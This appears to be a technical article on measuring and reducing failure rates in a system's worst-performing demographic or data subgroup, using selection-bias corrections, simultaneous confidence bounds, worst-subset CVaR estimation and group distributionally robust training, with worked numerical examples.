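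*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the same bias makes many common measures exaggerate the differences between groups. The slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) extend this to the largest deviation from the average and state that the bias depends on how an evaluator divides people into groups. Comparing a division by sex with one by sex, age and ethnicity can therefore mislead, because the second has more groups with fewer people in each.

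The basic correction for the variance between groups subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance. In the example with 20 groups, this removes the apparent variation on average. Lum and colleagues developed a version that includes an estimate of its uncertainty, and the differences between groups in a real data set were no longer statistically significant after this correction. The corrected variance doesn't show how bad the worst group is, because one group with a very high failure rate can produce the same variance as several groups with slightly raised rates.

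Testing only the group that looks worst, with the same data that made it look worst, often leads to a false conclusion about that group. In about 44% of audits like the one above, the group with the most failures has ten or more in 100 cases. An auditor who ran an uncorrected test on that group would conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate exceeds 5%, although no group's does. With the correction for 20 groups, that conclusion would require at least 13 failures, and a group reaches that number in only about 3% of audits.

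Alternatively, testers can draw fresh cases from the group that looked worst and apply the ordinary test for a single group. They must leave the old cases out of this test, because pooling them with the new ones would keep part of the bias.

### Proving that one group is bad

Testers can often show that a group has a high failure rate with a few dozen cases from that group. If they choose the group and the number of cases in advance, two failures in 35 cases show with 95% confidence that the group's failure rate is above 1%. A group that fails 10% of the time would produce at least two failures in 88% of such tests. If the testers instead pick the worst of 100 groups after seeing the results, they need four failures in 35 cases rather than two. Showing that none of the 100 groups has a failure rate above 1% takes 29,900 cases, even if the system never fails.

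*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this asymmetry. An auditor can look at each result, choose the next group and stop at any time without invalidating the guarantees. With an ordinary test, an auditor who checked after every case and stopped at the first significant result would eventually find support for almost any claim, true or not.

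The method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that a group's failure rate is 10% rather than the permitted 1%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 10%/1%, or 10, and each success multiplies it by 90%/99%, or about 0.91. If every group's failure rate is within the 1% limit, the stake can't grow on average, whichever groups the auditor chooses. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who stops at 20 can reject the claim that every group meets the limit with 95% confidence.

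This freedom means the auditor needs stronger evidence. Two failures must occur within the first 18 cases for the stake to reach 20, whereas two in 35 are enough for a test with a fixed group and sample size. But the auditor doesn't need to know in advance where the failures are. Zhou and colleagues also describe versions that adjust the size of the bet or allow for a period in which the auditor is still searching.

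They tried these methods on a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditor, a program that learned from each result, was not told the categories. It concentrated on those with low accuracy and was better than a program with a fixed sampling plan at showing that the system fell below a threshold of 83%. In separate simulations, an auditor that knew the bad group from the start needed only about 15 to 25 cases.

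Passing such an audit proves much less. The auditor must first search a fixed number of cases for a bad group, because no valid test can reliably declare a pass earlier, as Zhou and colleagues prove. A pass means only that this auditor's search did not keep finding groups below the threshold. It certifies the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any bad group that exists, and only in the limit as the number of cases grows. In the simulations, weak auditors often passed systems that had a bad group. The experiments considered only groups with at least 5% of the cases.

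### Many overlapping groups

The Bonferroni correction makes bounds looser than necessary when groups overlap heavily. If "women" and "women over 30" contain mostly the same people, their observed rates will usually be too high or too low together, so their bounds need less correction than bounds for two separate groups. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, account for this with the bootstrap, which estimates random error by resampling the data.

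Their program draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It calculates how far each group's failure rate in this sample is from its rate in the original test, scales these differences by group size, and records the largest. The scaling keeps tiny groups, whose rates vary most, from determining the margin of error for all groups. The program repeats this hundreds of times, and the 95th percentile of the recorded differences gives a margin of error for every group at once.

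The method works even for some infinite collections of groups, such as all age ranges. In one example, Cherian and Candès used 4,000 cases to evaluate prediction intervals that missed the true outcome about 10% of the time. They examined 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input variable that ran from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, no range of length 1 had a miss rate above 19.8%. If the cases were spread evenly, such a range would hold a fifth of them, and dividing the overall miss rate by this share would give a looser limit of 50%.

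The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In simulations with 100 to 400 cases, bounds designed to all hold at once 90% of the time did so 81% to 87% of the time. At 81%, the chance that at least one bound fails is 19%, nearly twice the intended 10%, though Cherian and Candès describe the gap as minimal. With 1,600 cases, the bounds all held 88% to 91% of the time.

The bootstrap is also unsuitable for a test with no failures, because every resample also has none and the calculated margin is zero. Clopper-Pearson bounds with the Bonferroni correction remain valid.

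Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging groups with high failure rates than for certifying that groups are safe, because a false certificate does more harm. For flags, they limit the expected fraction that are false. They applied this to records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. With the expected fraction of false flags limited to 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25 for a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would have missed.

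Even the looser standard can fail when groups are small. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated audits with 1,000 cases and 26 separate groups, or about 38 cases per group. Two of the four methods it compared raised far more false flags than they should have. If a group has 38 cases and no failures, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 7.6%, or 15% after correcting for 26 groups.

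### Borrowing strength from other groups

A hierarchical model uses results from all the groups to estimate the failure rate in each, which statisticians call borrowing strength. It assumes that the group rates come from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the data and moves each group's estimate towards the average. The estimates for groups with few cases move the most.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a related method, generalized linear mixed models, for AI benchmarks. These can estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used them in testing 22 language models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, the method gives narrower confidence intervals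 than simple averages for accuracy on new questions of the same kind. It requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used five attempts at a task to estimate how consistently systems would succeed over 60. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, modelling the shared distribution of success rates lowered the average error from 13.7 points with a simple estimate to 1.4. But the simple estimate was better on two other data sets when the number of attempts to predict was no larger than the number observed.

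These improvements are in average error, and a method that reduces average error can still do badly on the worst group. Suppose a model estimates from other groups that failure rates are around 2%, and this estimate is weighted as if it came from 100 cases with two failures. For a new group with 20 cases and no failures, the 95% upper limit is 3.9% under the model and 13.9% under the Clopper-Pearson method. The lower figure is reasonable if the group resembles the others.

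Now suppose that this group's true failure rate is 10%. The system would fail twice in 20 cases on average, and with two failures the model's upper limit is 6.4%. The limit reaches 10% only with six or more failures, which happens in about 1% of such tests, so the limit would be below the true rate about 99% of the time. The model's 95% confidence applies to groups drawn from the distribution it assumes, and the worst group may not fit that distribution.

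Hierarchical models are useful for deciding which groups to test further and for estimating failure rates in groups known to be similar. To certify the worst group, evaluators should still use a bound based on that group's own cases.

### Intersections and tiny groups

The number of groups grows very quickly when evaluators combine attributes. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 combinations from three yes-or-no attributes, a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. Simultaneously bounding the failure rate of every combination at 1% would take 1,081 cases from each, with no failures, or 2.8 million cases in all.

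Testing each attribute separately needs far fewer people, because each person counts towards six groups at once. The attributes have 30 values between them, and each value needs 637 cases. A perfectly balanced sample of 7,644 people would be enough for all 30 bounds. But it would contain only about three people from each combination of values, and finding no failures in three cases gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate.

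Stronger conclusions about combinations require assumptions about how the attributes interact. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes work by Molina and Loiseau that identifies when results for single attributes are enough to bound unfairness in their combinations. The paper also proposes its own Bayesian method for small groups.

Some groups are too small for a test to reach any firm conclusion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a group's results must be before a test can detect a difference. Suppose that 10% of all applicants are rejected. At the 5% significance level, a test can't show that a group of one has a higher rejection rate, even if its only member is rejected. It can show this for a group of two only if both are rejected, for a group of ten only if at least four are, and for a group of 100 only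 if at least 16 are.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such groups. Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's gap from the overall result by the group's share, and requiring the product to be small. This makes estimation possible, because the standard loosens as data become scarcer. Himmelreich and colleagues object that it also permits worse treatment of small minorities. With a tolerance of 1%, a system could fail on every member of a group whose share is below 1% and still count as fair.

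The rule can also discourage developers from collecting data. Himmelreich and colleagues consider a model that is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. The weighted gap is 0.7 percentage points if the group makes up 1% of the data and 14 points if it makes up 20%. Adding people from the group to the data could therefore turn a pass into a fail without any change in the model.

The objection is persuasive where testers can find more people from the group. A group that makes up 0.1% of users would supply only about three cases in a random test of 3,000, but among ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025 it would have been about 800,000 people. Testers could assess such a group with a targeted sample even if a random sample included too few of its members.

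Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring the same minimum accuracy for every group, and describe two ways to assign the burden of proof. The "optimist" considers a system fair until the data show that some group falls below the minimum, while the "pessimist" considers it unfair until the data show that every group is above it. Like the National Physical Laboratory's criterion for face recognition, the optimist's rule is easy to pass with very little data. The pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect more data.

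The formula that Himmelreich and colleagues use for the pessimist's rule subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the observed accuracy, so it fails for the smallest groups. If a group has one person and the system is right about that person, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives a minimum accuracy of 100% and the group passes. The Clopper-Pearson calculation gives a minimum of 5% for the same group.

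## When the worst group has not been named

Most of the methods so far need someone to name the groups. An evaluator who doesn't want to depend on a list could instead measure how often the system fails on the worst subset of a given size, such as the worst 10% of cases, whatever those cases have in common. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the overall failure rate already determines this number. To learn more, the evaluator has to limit which subsets count.

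### The worst tenth of the cases

The average loss over the worst fraction α of cases is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which investors use to measure portfolio risk. In a test of 1,000 cases with α = 10%, CVaR is the average of the 100 largest losses.

When each case either passes or fails, the worst subset is the group described earlier that contains all the failures and enough successes to reach the required size, or only failures if the overall failure rate p is at least α. Therefore

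CVaR = min(1, p/α),

as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove. This is also the limit that an overall rate of p sets for a named group with share α. A system with an overall failure rate of 2% has a failure rate of 20% on its worst tenth, whether its failures all come from one language or occur equally often in every language. Ranking systems by this measure gives the same order as ranking them by overall rate, except that it can't separate systems that reach 100%.

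CVaR is more informative when losses vary in size, such as the error in a predicted drug dose, or when a system answers partly at random. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five classifiers that are each right on 90% of cases and never fail on the same case as one another. For each classifier, the worst 10% of cases are all failures, so its CVaR is 100%. A system that picks one of the classifiers at random for each case is also right 90% of the time, but no case has a failure probability above 20%, so its CVaR is 20%.

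When a language model samples its answers, each prompt also has a failure probability, and evaluators could look for the worst tenth of prompts. They would need many answers per prompt, because the highest observed rates overstate the true ones, as they do for groups. If every prompt has a failure probability of exactly 10% and evaluators sample five answers to each, the tenth of prompts with the highest observed failure rates will show about 38% failures. Evaluators can again correct this by measuring the chosen prompts with fresh answers.

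### Subsets defined by chosen attributes

Li and colleagues allow only subsets that depend on chosen attributes, Z, such as a user's age and language or the place and date of a photograph. A subset can then contain a larger share of cases with certain attributes, but it can't single out the failures among cases with the same attributes. The evaluator works out the expected loss for each value of Z, written μ(Z), then takes the CVaR of μ(Z) instead of the individual losses.

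Suppose that a chatbot has the following failure rates for four combinations of age and language.

| Requests from | Share of requests | Failure rate | Contribution to the overall rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking adults | 70% | 0.5% | 0.35 |
| English-speaking minors | 15% | 1% | 0.15 |
| Spanish-speaking adults | 10% | 2% | 0.20 |
| Spanish-speaking minors | 5% | 12% | 0.60 |

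The overall failure rate is 1.3%. For α = 10%, the worst subset contains all requests from Spanish-speaking minors and a random half of those from Spanish-speaking adults. Its failure rate is the average of 12% and 2%, or 7%. The same result follows from a formula that also works for continuous attributes:

W = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)]/α }.

The minimum occurs when η is the failure rate at the edge of the worst subset, here 2%. Only Spanish-speaking minors have a higher failure rate, by 10 points, and they make up half of the subset, so W is 2% + 5% = 7%.

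The next table gives the worst-subset failure rate for other choices of α and Z.

| α | Age and language | Language only | Age only | Any subset, p/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 12% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 26% |
| 1% | 12% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 100% |

### Estimating the worst subset

With four combinations, an evaluator can simply count failures in each. With continuous attributes or dozens of them, most combinations occur once or never, so the evaluator has to estimate μ(Z) with a model. Li and colleagues do this in two stages:

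1. Divide the test cases into several parts and set one aside. On the others, train a model to predict the system's loss from Z. Any machine-learning method will do.
2. On the part set aside, calculate the CVaR of the predicted losses. Then correct it by adding the average difference between actual and predicted loss among the cases that the model places in the worst fraction α.

The evaluator repeats this with each part in turn and averages the results. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the corrected figure is essentially the observed failure rate among the cases that the model predicted were most likely to fail. The model wasn't trained on those cases, so their actual outcomes can't affect which ones it ranks as worst.

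If the model selects the wrong cases, the estimate will tend to be too low, because no subset of the same size has a higher expected failure rate than the worst one. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low one may only mean that the model predicts failures badly.

Li and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, even if the model of μ(Z) improves more slowly. This gives an approximate confidence interval for large tests. The proof assumes that μ(Z) varies continuously around the edge of the worst subset, which isn't true of the four combinations above.

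For a test of limited size, their bound on the error has the form

(C/α)(√r + √(ln(2/δ)/n)) + (2/α)b,

for losses between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of parts. Here r measures the complexity of the models considered in the first stage, b is the error that even the best of them would make, and δ sets the risk that the bound fails. The constant C has no stated value, so evaluators can't use the formula to calculate a margin of error. It does show how the cost grows. Every term contains 1/α, so halving the size of the subset doubles the bound, and restoring it takes about four times as many cases, even if b is zero.

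Li and colleagues tried the method on four neural networks that sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. They used 11,483 images taken up to 2013 and defined subsets by attributes such as location and cloud cover, both with and without the true land use among them. They measured loss with cross-entropy, which is highest when a network is confident and wrong.

| Network | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
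|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest loss on the worst subsets by a wide margin, which grew as α shrank. CLIP WiSE-FT was also the most accurate network on 22,108 later images. This is encouraging but limited evidence for the method. Li and colleagues compared only four networks, and they included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had already found it robust.

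### Searching a large class of groups

Another approach is to check every group in a large class. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, begin with an example of why checking one attribute at a time isn't enough. Adapted to failure rates, the example is a system that fails on every Black man and every White woman and on nobody else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the failure rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and White people, but 100% for Black men and for White women.

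The class can't include every conceivable group. As Kearns and colleagues point out, someone could then accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified, who are the same uninformative set of failures as before. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its groups can divide in every possible way. This limit rules out any class that can pick out an arbitrary set of cases, because such a class has an unlimited VC dimension.

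For a fixed system, the number of test cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, not the number of groups. In their example, d yes-or-no attributes define 2^d groups, but the number of cases needed grows only in proportion to d/ε², where ε is the permitted error. By a standard calculation, about 53,000 random cases are enough to estimate every group's contribution to the overall failure rate, π_g p_g, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence when there are ten attributes and 1,024 groups. For 20 attributes and about a million groups, 88,000 are enough.

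These numbers look small because the guarantee is weak for small groups. Dividing by the group's share turns an error of one percentage point into five points for a group with a 20% share and 100 points for a group with a 1% share.

Finding the worst group can be harder than collecting the data. With 50 attributes there would be about 10^15 groups, too many to check individually. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to a learning problem, in which an algorithm must predict the system's decisions from people's attributes nearly as well as the best rule in a given class. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can do this in a reasonable time for every population, even if the groups are simple combinations of attributes. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method for a restricted version of the problem and proves that it can't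 extend far to richer classes.

The result concerns the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often work well on real data. An auditor can train a model to predict failures from people's attributes, then test the group it identifies on fresh cases. Kearns and colleagues did this with linear regression on a data set about communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and found that standard training had produced violations in subgroups. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments found that common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfied the requirement for each attribute separately but violated it for combinations of attributes.

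If the search finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether there is no bad group or the search missed one. The bootstrap of Cherian and Candès has the same difficulty with very rich classes of groups, because it has to find the largest deviation over all the groups in every resample.

### Failures that match no recorded attribute

All these methods search only among recorded attributes. The best-known cases in which the important attribute was missing come from medical imaging. A data set may label an image "lung cancer" without noting whether the tumour is solid or partly transparent, or whether it is in the centre of the lung or near the edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who found the differences of up to 20% mentioned earlier, describe three ways to look for such hidden groups: specialists can add finer labels to the test images, specialists can look for patterns in the system's errors,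 or software can cluster the images without using labels.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have. Clustering images only partly solves this problem. Programs usually cluster images by a neural network's internal representation of them, but training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. If a scanner setting causes the errors, the representation may contain little trace of it.

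### Best at one hospital and worst at another

MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports a different result from the one measured in the widely reported MIT study it covers. It says that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, which would suggest that hidden groups can be very large.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. They used images from four collections for training and tested the models on a fifth, which had 71,433 images. Models that were more accurate on the first four collections were usually more accurate on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.85 across models. The researchers then used an algorithm to search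 the fifth collection for subsets in which this correlation was as low as possible. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the collection, the correlation was −0.46.

A correlation of −0.46 means that models with higher accuracy in the first setting tended to have lower accuracy on the subset. The most accurate model in the first setting was not necessarily the least accurate on the subset, and the correlation doesn't give any model's failure rate. The 75% figure is the top of a range. For a data set of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had 250 of 3,929 images, or 6%.

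The algorithm chose the images based on which models got them right, and this kind of selection can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose Model A is right on 87 of 100 images and Model B on 82, including ten that only A gets right and five that only B does. Removing the ten leaves 90 images, on which B is right 91% of the time and A 86%. Someone could then report that A, the better model overall, is worse on 90% of patients, although it does worse than B on only five images.

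Chance is not a plausible explanation for the negative correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using 60% of the models, tuned the procedure on another 20% and calculated the correlations on the remaining 20%. If the selection had only exploited random errors of individual models, the negative correlation would have vanished in the held-out models. It also persisted, though more weakly, when the two sets of models had different architectures. In random subsets of 55,000 images, the correlation was still 0.84.

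These checks don't show that the subset is as large as it seems. Images that every model gets right hardly affect the correlation, but they count towards the size of the subset, like the images on which A and B agree. The published 75% is the size of the largest subset tested that still had a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Better models could be doing worse on only a much smaller part of that subset.

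Wrong labels could also produce the pattern, even in held-out models, because a better model is more likely to contradict a wrong label and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the correlation is near zero on the images most models get wrong. But models' scores hardly differ on images that nearly all of them get wrong, so the correlation there would be weak whatever the cause. General vision-language models with no specific training for the task provide better evidence against this explanation. Those that did better on the familiar collections also did better on the selected X-rays, with a correlation of 0.94, which would be surprising if wrong labels dominated the subset.

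The study held out models for testing, but not images. Because the subset is defined by a list of images rather than a rule, a hospital can't tell whether a new patient belongs to it. One category of disorders of the lining around the lungs was more common in the subset, appearing in 68% of its images compared with 61% of the full collection. To confirm that this difference matters, researchers would have to name patients with these disorders as a group in advance and compare the models on new patients from that group.

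The study is good evidence that the most accurate model on average needn't be the best for every part of a new population, but it doesn't establish that the best models fail most patients. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their abstract that the reassuring correlation "is often" an artefact of averaging, but changed this to "can be" in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

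### Who chooses the attributes and the share

Evaluators who use Z and α instead of a list of groups still have to choose Z and α, and these choices can determine the result. In the chatbot example, the worst-subset failure rate for α = 5% is 3.8% if Z is age and 12% if Z is age and language. If Z were the last digit of the user's account number, it would probably be 1.3%, the same as the overall rate. If Z describes each case so fully that it determines whether the system fails, the result is p/α again.

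Li and colleagues see the choice of Z as an advantage because evaluators can match it to the harm that worries them. They suggest setting α to the size of a real group that the system must serve. In a study of 4,788 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin, they chose 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. The average squared error of the predicted doses (on a square-root scale) was up to six times higher in the worst 5% of patients than overall. Simple linear regression did about as well in the worst 5% as three more complex methods.

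Evaluators who can't settle on a share α can set the highest acceptable loss and report the smallest α at which the worst subset meets it. For the chatbot, with a limit of 5% and age and language as Z, this threshold is about 16%. Every subset that depends only on those two attributes and contains at least that share of requests has a failure rate of 5% or less.

This reply works for α, since a developer can publish the whole curve and let readers choose a point on it. It works less well for Z, because a developer can't publish results for attributes that weren't recorded. A developer could truthfully report that no subset defined by age has a failure rate above 5%, even though Spanish-speaking minors have a failure rate of 12%. Adding an attribute to Z can raise the true worst-subset rate but never lower it, so the rate for age alone is a minimum for any richer description of the users.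 The maximum is p/α, whatever the attributes. Given an overall rate of 1.3% and the developer's 3.8% for age, the worst 5% of requests under a richer description could have a failure rate anywhere from 3.8% to 26%.

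## Training a model for its worst group

Developers can try to lower the worst group's failure rate during training by changing what the training minimises. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training cases. The loss measures how wrong the model is on a case. Training uses a loss that changes smoothly instead of a count of failures, because the count often stays the same when the model improves slightly. A group with 1% of the cases has a weight of only 1% in the average, so a model can do very badly on that group with little increase in its average loss.

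### The minimax objective

Write L_g(θ) for the average loss in group g of a model with parameters θ. ERM minimises Σ π_g L_g(θ), the average weighted by each group's share. The minimax objective chooses the model whose largest group loss is smallest:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

This model also has the smallest possible worst-case loss over all mixtures of the groups. Suppose that the groups' shares in use are q_1, ..., q_k, which can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The average loss in use is then Σ q_g L_g(θ). A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, and it equals that value when the worst group has a share of 100%. Therefore

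max over g of L_g(θ) = max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ).

A limit on the worst group's loss therefore also limits the average loss under any mix of the same groups, and the same is true of failure rates. If more users of the chatbot in the earlier example wrote in Swahili, its overall failure rate would rise from 0.23%, but no mix of its three languages could push it above the 5% rate for Swahili. The limit doesn't cover a fourth language, or Swahili requests of a different kind.

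Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to minimise its worst expected loss over a set of possible populations. In group DRO, this set consists of all mixtures of named groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) gives a group DRO algorithm that works with large neural networks.

### Two rounds of group DRO

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to 1. It repeats three steps:

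1. Pick a group at random, with the same probability for each group, then pick a training case from it and calculate the model's loss on that case.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the case, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so they have more influence on the model until their losses fall.

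Suppose a model consists of a single number, θ. The right answer is 0 for group A, which has 90% of the training cases, and 1 for group B, which has 10%. The loss is the squared distance from the right answer, θ² for group A and (θ − 1)² for group B. ERM gives θ = 0.1. The table starts from that value, with equal weights on the two groups and η = 1. Every round uses both groups to keep the arithmetic simple.

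| | θ | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Weight, group A | Weight, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After round 1 | 0.395 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| After round 2 | 0.564 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

In round 1, the algorithm multiplies group A's weight by e^0.01, or 1.01, and group B's by e^0.81, or 2.25. After rescaling, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69. The slope of the weighted loss at θ = 0.1 is 2 × (0.1 − 0.69) = −1.18, so a downhill step of 0.25 times the slope's size raises θ by 0.295. In round 2, the multipliers are 1.17 and 1.44, the slope is −0.68, and θ rises by another 0.169.

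Group A now has the larger loss, so its weight starts to rise again. In later rounds θ climbs to about 0.64, then falls back and settles at 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. Group B's loss has fallen from 0.81, but group A's has risen from 0.01, and the average loss over all training cases has risen from 0.09 to 0.25.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, like the bowl-shaped loss in this example, the algorithm's expected error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. An earlier algorithm updated the model only on the worst group at each step, which was unstable in some experiments. Changing the group weights gradually avoids this instability and adds less than 5% to the running time of standard training.

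In the example, fixed equal weights would also have given θ = 0.5. When losses are convex, some fixed set of weights always makes the minimax model optimal, but finding those weights generally means solving the minimax problem first. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two training cases in which the minimax model has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a model with a worst loss of 1.

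### A group with irreducible noise

The minimax objective can give a bad result when one group is harder to predict than the others for reasons that no model can change. Suppose the right answers in group B vary randomly around 1 with a variance of 1. Group B's loss is then (θ − 1)² + 1, which is never below 1 and exceeds group A's loss for every θ below 1. Minimax training therefore sets θ to 1, which lowers group B's loss from 1.81 to 1 but raises group A's from 0.01 to 1. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) derives the same kind of formula for linear regression, where each group's noise variance is added to its loss.

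The usual solution is to compare excess losses. A group's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss any available model could achieve on it, so the irreducible noise cancels out. In the example, minimising the largest excess loss gives θ = 0.5 again, with an excess of 0.25 for both groups. Duchi and Namkoong describe a related method by Meinshausen and Bühlmann, which maximises the explained variation in the group where it is lowest.

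Using excess loss solves the problem only if developers can estimate the best achievable loss for each group. They could train a separate model on each group, but a model trained on a few dozen cases will usually be poor. Developers would then mistake its high loss for noise and set too low a standard for the group with the least data. They can also reduce some noise by collecting better data. If a speech recogniser makes many errors on one dialect because the recordings are bad, better recordings would help more than any change in the objective.

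Groups with equal excess losses can also have unequal total losses. At θ = 0.5, group B's total loss is 1.25 and group A's is 0.25. Excess loss is a sensible guide for training, but a limit on the failure rate that users experience must apply to total loss.

### Other groups getting worse for no gain

The minimax objective depends only on the worst group, so it has the same value for two models that do equally badly on that group. For example, its value is 5 for a model with losses of 5, 1 and 1 in three groups, and also for a model with losses of 5, 4 and 4. Training could end with the second model, which is worse for two groups and better for none. Philosophers call this levelling down.

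Requiring Pareto efficiency rules this out. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other available model is better for one group without being worse for another. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024) cites a 2020 paper by Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro that combines Pareto efficiency with the minimax objective under the name "minimax Pareto fairness". A simple way to get a Pareto-efficient model is to add a small multiple of the average loss to the minimax objective. In the example, the average would break the tie in favour of the first model. The worst group's loss may then be slightly above its minimum, by an amount that shrinks with the multiple.

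Pareto efficiency doesn't settle whether a small gain for the worst group justifies a large loss for everyone else. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) compare training for the worst group with John Rawls's principle that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. They acknowledge that their approach inherits the objections to Rawls, including that the principle is extremely averse to risk. The economist John Harsanyi preferred to maximise total welfare while counting each further gain to a person for less. Developers who find the minimax objective too extreme can choose one between it and the average.

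### Training without group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training case. Without labels, developers can minimise CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. Duchi and Namkoong treat this as one form of DRO. CVaR is an upper limit on the average loss of every group that makes up at least α of the cases, whether or not the group has been labelled. In each training step, only the cases with the highest losses affect the model.

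In the original two-group example, without noise, α = 100% is the same as ERM and gives θ = 0.1. An α of 50% gives θ = 0.2, and an α of 20% or less gives 0.5, the minimax solution. Training can reach this solution without group labels because every member of a group has the same loss, so the worst cases are exactly the members of the worst group.

The same data could have come from a single group in which 10% of the labels are wrong. The right answer would then be 0 for everyone, but minimizing CVaR with α = 10% would still move θ to 0.5 because of the errors. Hashimoto and colleagues list this among the open questions about their method, since high losses caused by bad data can look like the losses of a neglected minority. Group labels help, because a few wrong labels spread over a large group have little effect on that group's average loss.

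Hashimoto and colleagues minimise the worst expected loss over a different set of populations, those within a given distance, called the radius, of the training population P. They measure the distance to a population Q with the chi-square divergence, the average over P of (Q/P − 1)², where Q/P is how many times as likely a case is under Q as under P. If the smallest group has a share α of P, a radius of (1/α − 1)² is large enough to include every group.

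This radius is larger than necessary. For α = 10% it is 81, but 9 would be enough, because no case can be more than ten times as likely within the group as in the whole population, which limits the divergence to 1/α − 1. A larger radius includes more populations and so gives a looser bound. If a model fails on 1% of all cases, a group with a 10% share can have a failure rate of at most 10%. The worst population within a radius of 9 has a failure rate of 31%, and the worst within a radius of 81 has a failure rate of 91%.

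Training with the chi-square divergence is nevertheless simple. For a suitable threshold, it amounts to ignoring all losses below the threshold and minimising the average squared amount by which the others exceed it. Developers can choose the threshold by tuning. Hashimoto and colleagues chose this divergence because it is easy to optimise and did better than the alternatives in their experiments.

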